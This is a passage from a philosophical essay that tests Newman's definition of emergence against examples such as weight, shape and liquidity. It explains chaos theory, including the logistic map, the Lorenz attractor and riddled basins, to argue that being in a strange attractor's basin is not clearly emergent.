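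The other defect affects definitions that appeal to structure. John Searle, for instance, accepted a kind of emergence in which the causal interactions of a system's parts explain one of its features. Such a feature is no longer mysterious, but it may not be emergent either. If the parts and their arrangement explain it, somebody can presumably derive it from them, which would probably satisfy a reductionist. A definition therefore has to let emergent properties depend on structure without making them reducible to it.

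Newman's definition, which he used in both his 1996 and his 2001 article, compares two ideal theories. The higher-level theory might be psychology and the lower-level one neurobiology or physics. A property that the higher-level theory describes is emergent relative to the lower-level theory if and only if it meets three conditions, which in close paraphrase are:

1. The systems that have the property are structured aggregates of things that the lower-level theory describes, and their higher-level properties strongly supervene on their lower-level ones.
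2. It is epistemically impossible to identify any occurrence of the property with an occurrence of a property that is finitely definable in the lower-level theory.
3. Each occurrence of the property belongs to a class that is definable in the lower-level theory, and at least some members of this class are epistemically indistinguishable in that theory.

An ideal theory is the complete and correct theory of its subject, the one scientists would have if there were nothing left to discover. Newman answers Hempel and Oppenheim by comparing ideal theories, so that a property does not count as emergent merely because today's physics is unfinished. A property is finitely definable in a theory if a finite description in the theory's vocabulary specifies it. "Epistemically impossible" means that nobody could ever know something, however good the science. Two conditions are epistemically indistinguishable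 in a theory if nobody could use the theory to find out which of them a system is in. Two positions of a pendulum that differ only in the thousandth decimal place are a plausible example, if every measurement has limited precision.

The first clause makes the property depend on the lower level, and the second is meant to stop that dependence from becoming a reduction. The third connects the other two. Each occurrence of an emergent property falls under something physics can describe, so nothing ghostly has been added, but no one can tell from physics exactly which of several candidates has occurred.

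### Weight, shape and liquidity

A good definition should exclude properties that nobody regards as irreducible. Weight is the easiest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* points out that the weight of a whole is, in a sense, new, since no part of the object weighs that much. But for an object with n parts of mass m₁ to mₙ, in a place where the acceleration due to gravity is g, the weight W is:

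W = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)g

An object is an aggregate and its weight supervenes on its parts, so weight meets the first clause, though structure makes no difference here, since a wall weighs the same as the pile of bricks it came from. Weight fails the second clause because "the sum of the weights of the parts" is a finite description in the vocabulary of mechanics. A property can fail this clause without being exactly additive. A helium nucleus has slightly less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately, because they give off energy when they bind. Mill would have to call that heteropathic, but it still fails Newman's second clause because a finite formula describes it.

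Shape, unlike weight, depends on how the parts are arranged, since the same bricks can make a wall or an arch. A ball is spherical if every point on its surface is the same distance from one point inside it. This definition uses only positions and distances, which are already part of physics, so shape also fails the second clause.

Philosophers have often used liquidity as an example of emergence. No single molecule of water is liquid, but The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind shows how physics accounts for a closely related property, the cohesiveness of water. It first describes cohesiveness by what it does, as the property of having parts that attract one another, and then finds something physical that does this. A water molecule has an uneven distribution of electric charge because of its shape, so by Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges, water molecules attract one another.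 Molecules of hydrogen sulphide are chemically similar but do not form these bonds. Water therefore boils at 100 °C and hydrogen sulphide at about −60 °C, which is why water is a liquid at room temperature and hydrogen sulphide is a gas. An account of liquidity itself must add that the molecules stay together while remaining free to slide past one another, but that is also a finite description. So liquidity meets the first clause of Newman's definition and fails the second. Searle could count it as emergent because the interactions of the molecules explain it, but Newman's definition excludes it, as he intended.

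The third clause excludes none of these examples. The molecules in two drops of water might differ in position by less than any instrument could detect, so the possible exact states of a drop form a definable class with indistinguishable members. Much the same is true of wholes that differ slightly in weight or shape. Newman's definition therefore depends almost entirely on the second clause, particularly the word "finitely".

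### Why the description has to be finite

Without that word, nothing could be emergent. The first clause requires that some lower-level condition guarantee each occurrence of a higher-level property. If an endless list of these conditions, joined by "or", counted as a definition, every property that met the first clause would fail the second. Newman's restriction is also reasonable in itself, because nobody could write down an infinite disjunction, check a system against it, or use it as a bridge principle in a derivation of the kind Ernest Nagel described.

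The restriction applies to the length of the description, not the number of cases it covers. There are infinitely many ways to make up an object that weighs ten newtons, but one short phrase covers them all. So multiple realizability is not enough for emergence in Newman's sense. Newman's clause, unlike Fodor's argument, does not require the description to pick out a physical kind. If only three physical states could realize pain, the disjunction of the three would be a finite definition, and pain would not be emergent. Even monetary exchange, Fodor's example, would not be emergent if the list of physical forms that money could take were finite, however long. Anyone who rejects reduction for Fodor's reasons therefore needs a further argument to reach Newman's conclusion.

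Many properties, however, have no finite definition. All finite descriptions could in principle be put in a single list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every collection of whole numbers. So if a system has infinitely many possible states, most collections of those states have no finite description, and nobody could define the property of being in one of the states in such a collection. It would be absurd to call all of these properties emergent. Newman can avoid doing so because his definition covers only properties that an ideal higher-level theory describes, and no science will ever have a word for most of these collections. But an emergent property must then be orderly enough for one science to name and use, yet have no finite description in the vocabulary of another, which is an unusual combination.

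Broad's examples do not obviously have this combination. The lower-level condition for the properties of silver chloride is short, namely silver and chlorine in certain proportions and relations, and Broad held that nothing else has those properties. If perfect co-occurrence is enough for identification, his standard case of emergence fails Newman's second clause. Newman could reply that identification requires more, since a brute law might make two distinct properties occur together. But then the length of the description would no longer explain why the identification fails, and he would be relying on the kind of extra law that his appeal to chaos was supposed to make unnecessary. In Broad's cases we can say briefly what the whole is made of, but we cannot work out what it will do from anything about the parts, whereas Newman needs cases in which the ordinary laws suffice but there is no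 finite description.

### Whether ignorance can show what exists

The second clause concerns what it is impossible to know. Newman hoped that emergence would provide an alternative account of how psychology is related to biology or physics, but it is not obvious that a limit on knowledge can do this. Historians may never be able to establish whether one person carved two marks on a cave wall, but it does not follow that there were two carvers. Similarly, a mental occurrence might be identical to a physical one even if nobody could establish that it was.

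Broad has a reply to a similar complaint about his own test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that fundamental laws connect emergent properties to their bases, and the archangel's failure to predict those properties is a consequence of this. Newman cannot give this reply, because he has no additional laws to explain the ignorance. If his only evidence is that nobody can make the identification, he needs to rule out other causes of the failure.

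The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind distinguishes several reasons why a property may resist deduction. There may be more to the property than what it does, as many philosophers think is true of the way pain feels. Or nothing physical may have the effects that the property has. In either case the property is something over and above the physical. But deduction may also fail only because of our conceptual or computational limits, and the encyclopaedia gives the weather and other chaotic systems as examples. Newman's ideal theory is complete, so it removes some of these limits, but a person with a perfect theory may still have imperfect instruments. An archangel who could read off the exact state of a system could tell any two states apart. So whether an occurrence is "epistemically impossible" to identify depends on who is trying to identify it, and Newman's clause requires someone who knows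 all the laws but not all the facts.

Newman might drop the reference to what can be known and claim that no occurrence of an emergent property is in fact an occurrence of a finitely definable one. That would make the definition much harder to satisfy. Suppose a system has the property whenever a certain quantity lies in some range. Every range, however narrow, contains fractions, and a fraction has a finite description. When the quantity equals a fraction in that range, such as 1/3, the system has the higher-level property by being in a state that physics can describe in a few words. If the occurrence consists in that physical state, this one case violates the revised clause. It doesn't violate the original clause, because nobody could measure the quantity well enough to know that it was exactly 1/3. So Newman cannot simply delete "epistemically impossible", and as long as the phrase stays,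 his definition is partly about what observers can find out.

A better revision would compare whole properties instead of single occurrences. It would require that no finitely definable lower-level property belongs to exactly the same systems as the emergent one. A property could then count as emergent even if a few of the states that realize it had short descriptions. Whether the condition holds would depend on the vocabulary of the lower-level theory, including its mathematics, since a richer language can define more, but it would not depend on anyone's instruments. A property with no finite description might still be entirely physical. For example, a coastline made only of rock could have a shape too irregular for any formula to describe.

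Emergence in this revised sense would block one route to reduction, since nobody could state the two-way bridge principle that Nagel's model needs. That fits what Newman concluded in 1996 about relations between theories. But it would not add anything to the world that physics leaves out. A property of chaotic systems would also qualify only if people were unable to define it. Being unable to tell whether a system has the property is not enough. For most stones, nobody could ever show whether they had lain within a mile of Julius Caesar, yet that property can be defined in a few words.

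## How chaotic systems behave

Newman's candidate for an emergent property is being in the basin of attraction of a strange attractor. These terms come from dynamical systems theory, which studies how things change over time under a fixed rule.

### States, trajectories and attractors

The state of a system is everything about it now that affects what it will do next. For a pendulum swinging in one plane, the state is just its angle and velocity. Each pair of values is a point in a two-dimensional space, called the pendulum's state space. As the pendulum swings, the point representing its current state traces a path called a trajectory. A system that takes fifty numbers to describe has a fifty-dimensional state space, which can't be drawn but works in the same way.

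A rule determines how the system's state changes, either continuously, as differential equations do, or in separate steps, in which case mathematicians call the rule a map. The rule is deterministic if each state has only one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this condition "unique evolution". With smooth differential equations, exactly one trajectory passes through each point, so trajectories cannot cross or merge.

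Friction brings an ordinary pendulum to rest wherever it starts. The state of rest is an attractor, a set of states towards which the system moves from a range of starting states. Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues (1986) describe four kinds in their *Scientific American* article *Chaos*. The pendulum's attractor is a single point. In a pendulum clock, a spring or a weight replaces the energy lost to friction, so the pendulum settles into one regular swing. Its attractor is a closed loop. Two independent rhythms, as in some driven electrical oscillators, produce a trajectory that winds around a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If the ratio of the two frequencies cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers, the motion never exactly repeats, but it remains predictable because trajectories that start close together stay close together. On the fourth kind, a strange attractor, the motion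 never repeats and neighbouring trajectories separate.

In 1974 Jerry Gollub and Harry Swinney observed behaviour matching all four in one apparatus, a pair of nested cylinders with water between them. They rotated the inner cylinder and measured the water's velocity at one spot. When the cylinder turned slowly, the velocity was constant. As they turned it faster, the velocity began to oscillate at one frequency and then at two. The physicist Lev Landau had predicted further frequencies would appear one at a time, but a continuous range appeared suddenly. This was only indirect evidence of a strange attractor, because Gollub and Swinney had recorded a single point in the flow. Later measurements of the attractor's dimension supported this interpretation.

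A dripping tap is a more direct example. When the water runs a little faster than a slow drip, the drops can fall in a pattern that never repeats. Robert Shaw, who co-wrote the article, and his colleagues timed the drops with a microphone and plotted each interval against the next. Many of the plots showed a horseshoe-shaped curve, so the length of one interval constrained the length of the next. If stray vibrations or air currents had caused the irregularity, the points would have formed a featureless blob.

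A system can have more than one attractor. The pendulum of a stopped clock returns to rest after a small push, but a bigger push starts the clock ticking. The starting states that lead to rest are one basin of attraction, and those that lead to ticking are another.

### How fast errors grow

The logistic map is a chaotic system simple enough to work out by hand. Its state is one number x between 0 and 1, and each step replaces x with:

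x′ = 4x(1 − x)

With a starting value of 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the second gives 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. The table compares this trajectory with one that starts at 0.301. Its entries are rounded to four decimal places, with each gap calculated before rounding.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
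| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

In eight steps the gap grows from a thousandth to more than a quarter. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence. The growth is uneven because each step multiplies a small gap by roughly the size of the rule's slope, 4 − 8x. The slope is nearly 4 in size when x is close to 0 or 1, but only about 0.3 when x is 0.5376, so the third step shrinks the gap.

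The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average rate of growth. For this map, it is the long-run average of the logarithms of those factors:

λ = lim (1/N) Σ ln |4 − 8xᵢ|, as N → ∞

The sum runs over the first N states of the trajectory. As *On a generalization of the logistic map* explains, λ equals ln 2, or about 0.693, for almost all starts. One exception is 0, which never moves and where the factor is always 4. One way to derive the value ln 2 is to rescale x so that the rule becomes the tent map, which doubles numbers below ½ and replaces any other number x with 2 − 2x. Its slope is 2 or −2 everywhere except at the peak, so every step doubles a small error. The rescaling does not affect the long-run average. Eight doublings of 0.001 give 0.256, close to the gap in the table.

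An initial error of δ therefore grows to about 2ⁿδ after n steps, until it is as large as the range of x allows. If the starting value is known to within 10⁻¹⁰, the error is of order one after about 33 steps, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, and the forecast is then no better than a guess. Ten more decimal digits make the initial measurement ten billion times as precise but extend the forecast by only about 33 steps. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports the same ratio, about 3.3 steps for each digit of precision, from a study of computer rounding errors. These limits on forecasting hold even though this map has an exact solution.

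### The Lorenz attractor

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered sensitive dependence by accident around 1960. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) quotes his account. To repeat part of a computer weather simulation, he typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which had rounded them to three decimal places. The new run matched the old one at first, but the differences doubled about every four days of simulated weather, and sometime in the second month the two runs stopped resembling each other at all.

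The simulation had twelve variables, and Lorenz looked for a simpler system that would do the same. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, presented one with three, a crude model of a layer of fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = ρx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − βz

Here x is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction. The variable y is proportional to the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. The standard parameter values are σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 28. The products xz and xy make the equations nonlinear. Lorenz pointed out that constant heating would eventually produce a constant response in a linear system with friction.

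The fluid could in principle circulate steadily in either direction, but at ρ = 28 both steady states are unstable. The trajectory spirals outwards around one, crosses over, spirals around the other and comes back, and the number of circuits varies irregularly. In Lorenz's plots, the two spirals lay on two surfaces that seemed to merge. Since trajectories cannot merge, he concluded that each surface was really a pair of surfaces very close together. Following the four surfaces round another circuit, he inferred that there were really eight, and so on without end. The attractor is therefore a fractal, which has further detail at every magnification. Its dimension is about 2.06, slightly more than that of an ordinary surface.

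Stretching and folding produce this structure. The Lorenz equations shrink any volume of state space by a factor of almost a million per unit of time, but also pull neighbouring trajectories apart. A small blob of starting states therefore becomes a long, thin ribbon, which has to fold because the trajectories stay within a limited region. Crutchfield and colleagues compare the process to a baker kneading a drop of food colouring into dough. If each rolling doubles the drop's length, twenty rollings stretch it to more than a million times its original length, and the folding leaves it in fine layers throughout the dough.

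Lorenz also found that the height of each peak in z almost exactly determined the height of the next. When he plotted each peak against the next, the points lay on a tent-shaped curve, which he idealized as the tent map. The curve seemed steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, so any small difference between two sequences of peaks would grow. But he had only a finite series of computed values, and he acknowledged that this was not a mathematical proof.

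The doubt was reasonable, because a computer rounds its results at every step and a chaotic system magnifies the rounding errors. A computer also has a finite number of states, so its output must eventually repeat, even if the true solution never does. Motter and Campbell explain why such calculations are still informative. A computed trajectory soon departs from the true trajectory with the same starting point, but for a given stretch of time it stays close to the true trajectory from a slightly different starting point. Mathematicians call this shadowing. Shadowing makes Lorenz's pictures credible, but it does not prove that his equations have a strange attractor.

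The mathematician Stephen Smale made this the fourteenth in a list of problems for the twenty-first century. Tucker solved it with a computer-assisted proof in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (2002). He took a region of the plane z = 27, which trajectories cross repeatedly, and divided it into small rectangles. A program then followed each rectangle until it returned to the plane. To account for rounding, the program replaced each number with an interval certain to contain the true value, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. Near the origin the motion becomes so slow that this method fails, so Tucker analysed that part by hand, using coordinates in which the equations are almost linear.

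The calculation showed that every trajectory starting in the region returns to it, apart from those that run into the origin, and that repeated returns stretch small differences enough for the motion to be chaotic. Tucker thereby proved that the Lorenz equations have a strange attractor at the standard parameter values, and that the attractor persists when those values change slightly. He also proved that long-run averages are the same for almost every starting point in the basin. We can therefore predict what share of its time the system will spend in each part of the attractor, even if we cannot predict where it will be in the distant future.

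### Determinism without long-range prediction

None of these systems involves chance. *When more data become less informative* (2026) ran the logistic map on a small microcontroller and on an ordinary computer, with the same starting value and the same order of rounding. The two sequences, each about a million values long, agreed exactly. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the exact position of everything. Such an intellect, or Broad's archangel, could predict a chaotic system as far ahead as it liked. Human observers can't, because they know the starting state to only a limited number of digits.

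In practice the limit can be severe. Crutchfield and colleagues imagine a game of billiards in which the balls lose almost no energy. A player who ignored the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the galaxy would be unable to predict the cue ball's path after one minute. Once the error covers the whole attractor, an observer can no longer infer the later state from a rough measurement of the earlier one, but each state still leads to the next. Crutchfield and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that at this point "there is simply no causal connection between past and future".

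Prediction of chaotic systems over shorter periods can be very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that chaotic systems are unpredictable a myth, and mentions regions of the Lorenz system's state space where errors shrink for a while. Lorenz thought that precise weather forecasts of the very distant future were impossible, but he could not tell from his results whether "very distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

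### Chaos without attractors, and strangeness without chaos

A system needs friction, or some other form of dissipation, to have an attractor. If it conserves energy, any set of starting states keeps the same volume as the states evolve. The set can become long and tangled, but it cannot shrink onto a smaller set. Such systems can still be chaotic. Henri Poincaré found this kind of chaos in the late 1880s while studying three bodies moving under gravity, and similar chaotic orbits explain gaps in the asteroid belt and the rings of Saturn. A planetary system that conserves energy has no basins of attraction, so Newman's property does not apply to it.

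David Ruelle and Floris Takens introduced the term "strange attractor" in 1971 for attractors with chaotic motion, but many writers now use "strange" for an attractor's fractal shape and "chaotic" for its sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The two properties usually occur together, as in the Lorenz attractor. The logistic map with a multiplier of 4 is an exception. Its motion is chaotic, but its attractor, according to *Information Flow through a Chaotic Channel*, spans the whole interval from 0 to 1, so its shape is a line segment and not a fractal.

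Conversely, a system can have a fractal attractor but no positive Lyapunov exponent. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Fractal Properties of Robust Strange Nonchaotic Attractors in Maps of Two or More Dimensions*, prove this for some systems driven at frequencies whose combined pattern never repeats. *Strange Nonchaotic Attractors*, a review of the subject, describes such attractors as exotic but "not all that rare". Glendinning, in *How chaotic are strange nonchaotic attractors?*, proves that in the classic examples nearby trajectories eventually separate, but not exponentially fast, so whether the label "nonchaotic" fits depends on the definition of chaos.

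Mathematicians often prefer a definition that Robert Devaney gave in 1989. It requires three things of a set of states:

1. However close two states have to be, every state has a neighbour whose trajectory eventually moves at least some fixed distance away from its own.
2. Every state has periodic trajectories passing arbitrarily close to it.
3. Some trajectory leads from any region of the set, however small, to any other.

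Other mathematicians later proved that, for infinite sets, sensitive dependence follows from the other two conditions. The definition therefore needs a separate condition for periodic motion but not for sensitive dependence, which most people regard as the main feature of chaos.

Scientists tend to prefer the simpler test of a positive Lyapunov exponent, which they can calculate for a model and try to estimate from data. On its own, this test counts some systems that aren't chaotic. For example, the rule x′ = 1.1x multiplies every error by 1.1 at each step, so its exponent is positive, but its values just grow forever. The exponent is also defined for infinitely small errors over infinite time, which no experiment can provide. *Defining Chaos* (2015) proposes replacing these tests with a quantity called expansion entropy, which is positive when a system keeps stretching sets of states within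 a limited region. This definition covers sets that repel trajectories as well as attractors.

People have not agreed on one definition because they need definitions for different purposes, such as proving theorems or analysing measurements, and each definition gives odd results in some cases. The Lorenz attractor is chaotic under all three definitions, so Newman has at least one clear example. He still has to say whether his argument depends on the attractor's fractal shape or on the motion's sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

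### Basins with fractal boundaries

An attractor can have a complicated shape and a simple basin. Simulations suggest that almost every state of the Lorenz system leads to its strange attractor. An observer can therefore be practically certain that the system is in the basin while knowing almost nothing about its state. It is difficult, however, to predict where on the attractor the system will be later.

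A system can also be sensitive to its starting state without having a strange attractor. Motter and Campbell describe a strongly damped pendulum under a regular driving force, which ends up rotating either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both motions are periodic, so neither attractor is strange, and the pendulum is easy to predict once it has settled. But the boundary between the two basins is a fractal, and near it a tiny change in the starting state can reverse the final direction.

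Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, show how stretching and folding can create such a boundary. Their example starts with a rectangle of starting states between two attractors, one on the left and one on the right. At each step the rule stretches the rectangle and folds it into an S shape that lies across its original position. This divides the rectangle into seven vertical strips. The first and fifth land to the left of the rectangle and go to the left attractor, while the third and seventh land to the right and go to the right attractor. The other three land back inside the rectangle, so it is still undecided which attractor their states will reach. The next step divides each of these three into seven in the same way, which leaves nine thinner strips undecided, then 27, and so on. The total width of the undecided strips tends to zero, and the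 points that remain in the limit form the boundary. However closely one looks at the boundary, strips belonging to both basins lie side by side.

Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) found a way to measure how much this interferes with prediction. Suppose an observer knows the starting state to within an error ε. The outcome is uncertain for any start that is closer than ε to the boundary. For small errors, the share f of starts with an uncertain outcome follows a power law:

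f(ε) ∝ ε^α

Here α is the uncertainty exponent. To estimate it, researchers take many starting points, shift each one slightly in either direction, and count how many end up on a different attractor. They then repeat the count with smaller shifts. The exponent equals the dimension of the state space minus the dimension of the boundary. A smooth curve dividing a plane has dimension 1, so α is 1, and measuring ten times as precisely leaves a tenth as many starting points in doubt.

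A fractal boundary has a higher dimension than a smooth one, and so a smaller α. If the boundary in a plane has dimension 1.8, then α = 0.2, and each tenfold cut in the uncertain share requires measurements 10^(1/0.2), or 100,000, times as precise. McDonald and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal basin boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems.

Even so, a starting point off the boundary is some distance from it, and a measurement with an error smaller than that distance shows which basin the point is in. Only points on the boundary itself remain undecided at every level of precision, and in the strip example their total width is zero. Outcomes are harder to predict in a riddled basin, because every point in it has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different attractor.

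## Is being in a strange attractor's basin an emergent property?

Newman claims that "any chaotic nonlinear dynamical system" has an emergent property, namely that of being in a strange attractor's basin. To show this, he has to show that the property meets the three clauses of his definition. It must depend on the system's structured parts, nobody must be able to identify its occurrences with those of a finitely definable lower-level property, and each occurrence must belong to a definable class whose members are not all distinguishable. A reconstruction of his argument has seven steps:

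1. Every measurement has limited precision, so nobody can know the exact state of a physical system.
2. In a chaotic system, small errors about the state grow exponentially.
3. No finite description that anyone could obtain therefore fixes the system's exact state, its later path or the exact attractor it is heading for.
4. So nobody can identify the system's being in that attractor's basin with its having a finitely definable physical property. This satisfies the second clause.
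5. Physics can still define a class of similar attractors and establish that the system is in the basin of one of them, without establishing which. This satisfies the third clause.
6. The system is a structured aggregate, and its exact state and its laws together determine which basin it is in. This satisfies the first clause.
7. Being in the basin of a strange attractor is therefore an emergent property.

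A simple mechanical example helps in testing these steps. Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism*, describes a particle that moves along a line across two valleys, whose lowest points are at x = −1 and x = 1. Friction slows the particle while a regular force pushes it back and forth:

d²x/dt² = −γ dx/dt + 4x(1 − x²) + f sin ωt

Here x is the particle's position and t is time. With γ = 0.632, f = 1.0688 and ω = 2.2136, the particle ends up moving chaotically in one valley or the other. Each valley has its own strange attractor, so there are two basins. (A single particle is hardly a structured aggregate, but a fluid or a brain is.)

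Steps 1, 2 and 6 are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds to step 1 that measuring a system disturbs it slightly, and that the data needed for perfect accuracy would not fit in the universe. Sommerer's particle illustrates step 2. If an observer knows its starting state to eight decimal digits, the error grows to the size of the attractor in about 50 oscillations.

The problems are in steps 3 to 5 and in the word "any". Most of the objections below apply standard facts about dynamical systems and do not come from a published reply to Newman. Where a published critic raised a point, the critic is named.

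### What has a finite definition

Step 3 treats the system's exact state, its attractor and its basin as the same thing. Newman is right about the state. His bibliography lists articles on randomness by Gregory Chaitin and Joseph Ford, and Chaitin's definition supports him. Chaitin calls a string of digits random if no computer program much shorter than the string can print it. Almost every number between 0 and 1 has digits random in this sense, so for almost every position of the particle, no formula can replace the endless list of digits.

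But a short description can cover infinitely many states, even if most of them have no finite description of their own, just as one phrase covers every object that weighs ten newtons. The Lorenz equations take up three lines and need three parameter values, and together these fix an attractor with endlessly fine detail. There is nothing odd about this. The digits of π never end either, but π is just the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Once we have an attractor A, its basin B also has a short definition:

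B = {s : d(φₜ(s), A) → 0 as t → ∞}

Here φₜ(s) is the state that the system reaches at time t if it starts from s, and d is distance. In words, the basin is the set of starting states from which the system approaches the attractor. Both basins of Sommerer's particle have definitions of this kind. We can therefore say what it is for the particle to be in the right-hand basin even though nobody can write down its exact state, so step 4 does not follow from step 3.

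Newman might reply that "attractor" and "basin" are terms of dynamical systems theory that do not appear in the physics of molecules or neurons. But the definition of B uses only states, times, distances and limits, and physicists need limits even to define velocity. The variables in Lorenz's equations describe a whole layer of fluid, but physicists can also define them briefly, as averages over many molecules.

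A better reply is that the textbook parameter values are idealizations. In a real layer of fluid, the parameter ρ will be a number with endless digits rather than exactly 28. It will probably have no finite description, in which case the exact attractor has none either. This reply also makes sense of step 5. No instrument could distinguish a fluid with ρ = 28 from one with ρ = 28 plus a trillionth, so their attractors would be members of the class that Newman needs. However, his property is being in the basin of *a* strange attractor, which can be defined without parameter values. A system has the property if its laws give it a strange attractor and its state lies in that attractor's basin. Mathematicians disagree about how to define "strange attractor", but each definition is finite.

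The reply would also make far too many things emergent. A steel rod is an aggregate of atoms, and its length depends on how they are arranged. Its exact length in metres almost certainly has no finite description, and nobody could measure all the digits. The lengths within a billionth of a millimetre of it form a definable class, and nobody could tell all the members apart. So if limits on measurement were enough for emergence, the exact length of every rod would be emergent. Robert Batterman made a related point in a 1993 paper that Newman cites, where he criticized definitions of chaos that rely on unpredictability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of that paper, unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient to distinguish chaos from other behaviour.

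Newman could rightly answer that the rod's unmeasured digits never matter, whereas a chaotic system magnifies its unmeasured digits until they make a visible difference. But that difference is usually in where the system goes on its attractor, and Newman's property concerns which basin the system is in.

### Which basin, and where on the attractor

Ordinary basins are open sets, so every point in a basin has a surrounding region that lies in the basin too. This is because an ordinary attractor has a zone around it that no trajectory leaves, and every trajectory that starts in the basin enters this zone after a finite time. Over a finite time, trajectories that start close enough together stay close, even in a chaotic system, so all points near enough to the starting point also lead into the zone. An observer who measures the starting point precisely enough can therefore tell which basin it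 is in.

Sommerer's particle has a fractal boundary between its basins, but large areas of its state space contain no uncertainty about the outcome. Sommerer calls most places near the two attractors "safe". Near the boundary the uncertainty exponent is 0.85, so an observer must measure about 15 times as precisely to cut the uncertain share of starts to a tenth, compared with 10 times for a smooth boundary. Newman's second clause covers every occurrence of the property, and most occurrences here are easy to identify, so he cannot satisfy the clause by appealing only to the difficulty of prediction near such boundaries, which McDonald and colleagues studied.

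Sensitive dependence does not change this. Sommerer writes that after about 50 oscillations the observer knows only that the particle is "somewhere on the attractor". That is a poor forecast, but it is exactly the knowledge that Newman argues we cannot have.

The outcome can also be hard to predict when none of the attractors is strange. Physics Today's *Multistability and unpredictability* describes a toy pendulum with a magnet in its bob, which swings erratically above three other magnets marked "yes", "no" and "maybe" before it stops over one of them. Each attractor is a state of rest with its own basin, and the layout of the basins makes the answer hard to guess. If difficulty in telling which basin a system is in were enough for emergence, resting over "maybe" would be as good a candidate for an emergent property as anything in the Lorenz system.

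Newman's claim about "any" chaotic system is also too broad, because a chaotic system that conserves energy has no attractor and therefore no basin. This mistake does little harm to his argument, since he can restrict the claim to systems that lose energy, as brains do.

A more serious doubt, though not one directed at Newman, is whether real systems are fractal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work on this question by Orly Shenker (1994) and by David Avnir and colleagues (1998). Data from real systems show self-similar structure on only two or three scales, while a true fractal would have it on infinitely many. Quantum mechanics gives a reason to expect this, since Planck's constant limits how fine the structure of a physical state space can be. If real systems aren't fractal, none of them has a strange attractor in the strict geometrical sense, and Newman's property belongs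 only to mathematical models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers turn continuous measurements into finite strings of digits, and that alone would destroy any finer structure.

Peter Smith (1998) accepted that the attractor's infinite detail is surplus mathematical structure but argued that the stretching and folding behind it are real. Jeffrey Koperski (2001) objected that scientists cannot simply discard such structure, because they need the same sort to describe non-chaotic attractors. Newman could side with Smith, but he could then no longer use the attractor's endless detail to argue that it lacks a finite definition, since a few sentences can describe stretching and folding.

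### Riddled and intermingled basins

The argument would be stronger if there were basins whose membership no finite measurement could settle. Mathematicians had discovered some by 1992, four years before Newman published his article. Sommerer recounts how James Alexander was studying a map of the complex plane, using software by his colleague James Yorke, when he noticed two attractors that seemed to cross. This was puzzling because trajectories cannot cross. Each basin also appeared to have holes at every scale, and every hole was a piece of the other basin. Alexander and Yorke, with Zhiping You and Ittai Kan, proved that the effect was not a computer error. They called such basins riddled. Mathematicians call two basins intermingled when each riddles the other.

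Alexander's map lacked the smoothness that the laws of mechanics usually have, so some of his colleagues suspected that the result had no bearing on physics. Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott answered them in 1993 by finding riddled basins in a system that obeys Newton's second law. The version in Sommerer's article takes the particle in two valleys and lets it move sideways as well. Its potential energy is:

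V(x, y) = (1 − x²)² + sy²(x² − p) + ky⁴

Here y is the sideways position, and the constants are s = 20, p = 0.098 and k = 10. Friction and the regular push along x are the same as before. The sideways force is the slope of V in the y direction with its sign reversed:

−∂V/∂y = −2sy(x² − p) − 4ky³

Both terms of the sideways force contain y, so the force is zero when y is zero. A particle that starts on the line y = 0 with no sideways velocity therefore stays on the line and behaves exactly as in the simpler example, with the same two strange attractors.

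Just off the line, the first term dominates. It pulls the particle back towards the line when x² is greater than p and pushes it away when x² is less than p, which is within about 0.31 of the centre. Because the motion along x is chaotic, the particle alternates irregularly between being pulled and being pushed. The pull is slightly stronger on average. The Lyapunov exponent for sideways separations is about −0.012, so small sideways displacements shrink slowly in the long run. Most trajectories that start very close to an attractor end up on it, but some follow an unusual course for long enough to be thrown off the line, and these can finish in the other valley. *Riddling bifurcation in chaotic dynamical systems* traces the onset of riddling to a periodic trajectory inside the attractor. Holes open in the basin once nearby trajectories start to move sideways away from that trajectory.

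As a result, every starting point that leads to the right-hand attractor has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to the left-hand one, and these make up more than zero per cent of every region around it, however small. The same is true with left and right swapped. Neither basin contains an open region, so the argument that finite precision is enough no longer applies. Sommerer compares this to a continent where water spilled anywhere along the Atlantic coast might end up in the Pacific. The uncertainty exponent is around 0.01, so placing the particle ten billion times as accurately would reduce the uncertainty about its destination by only about a quarter.

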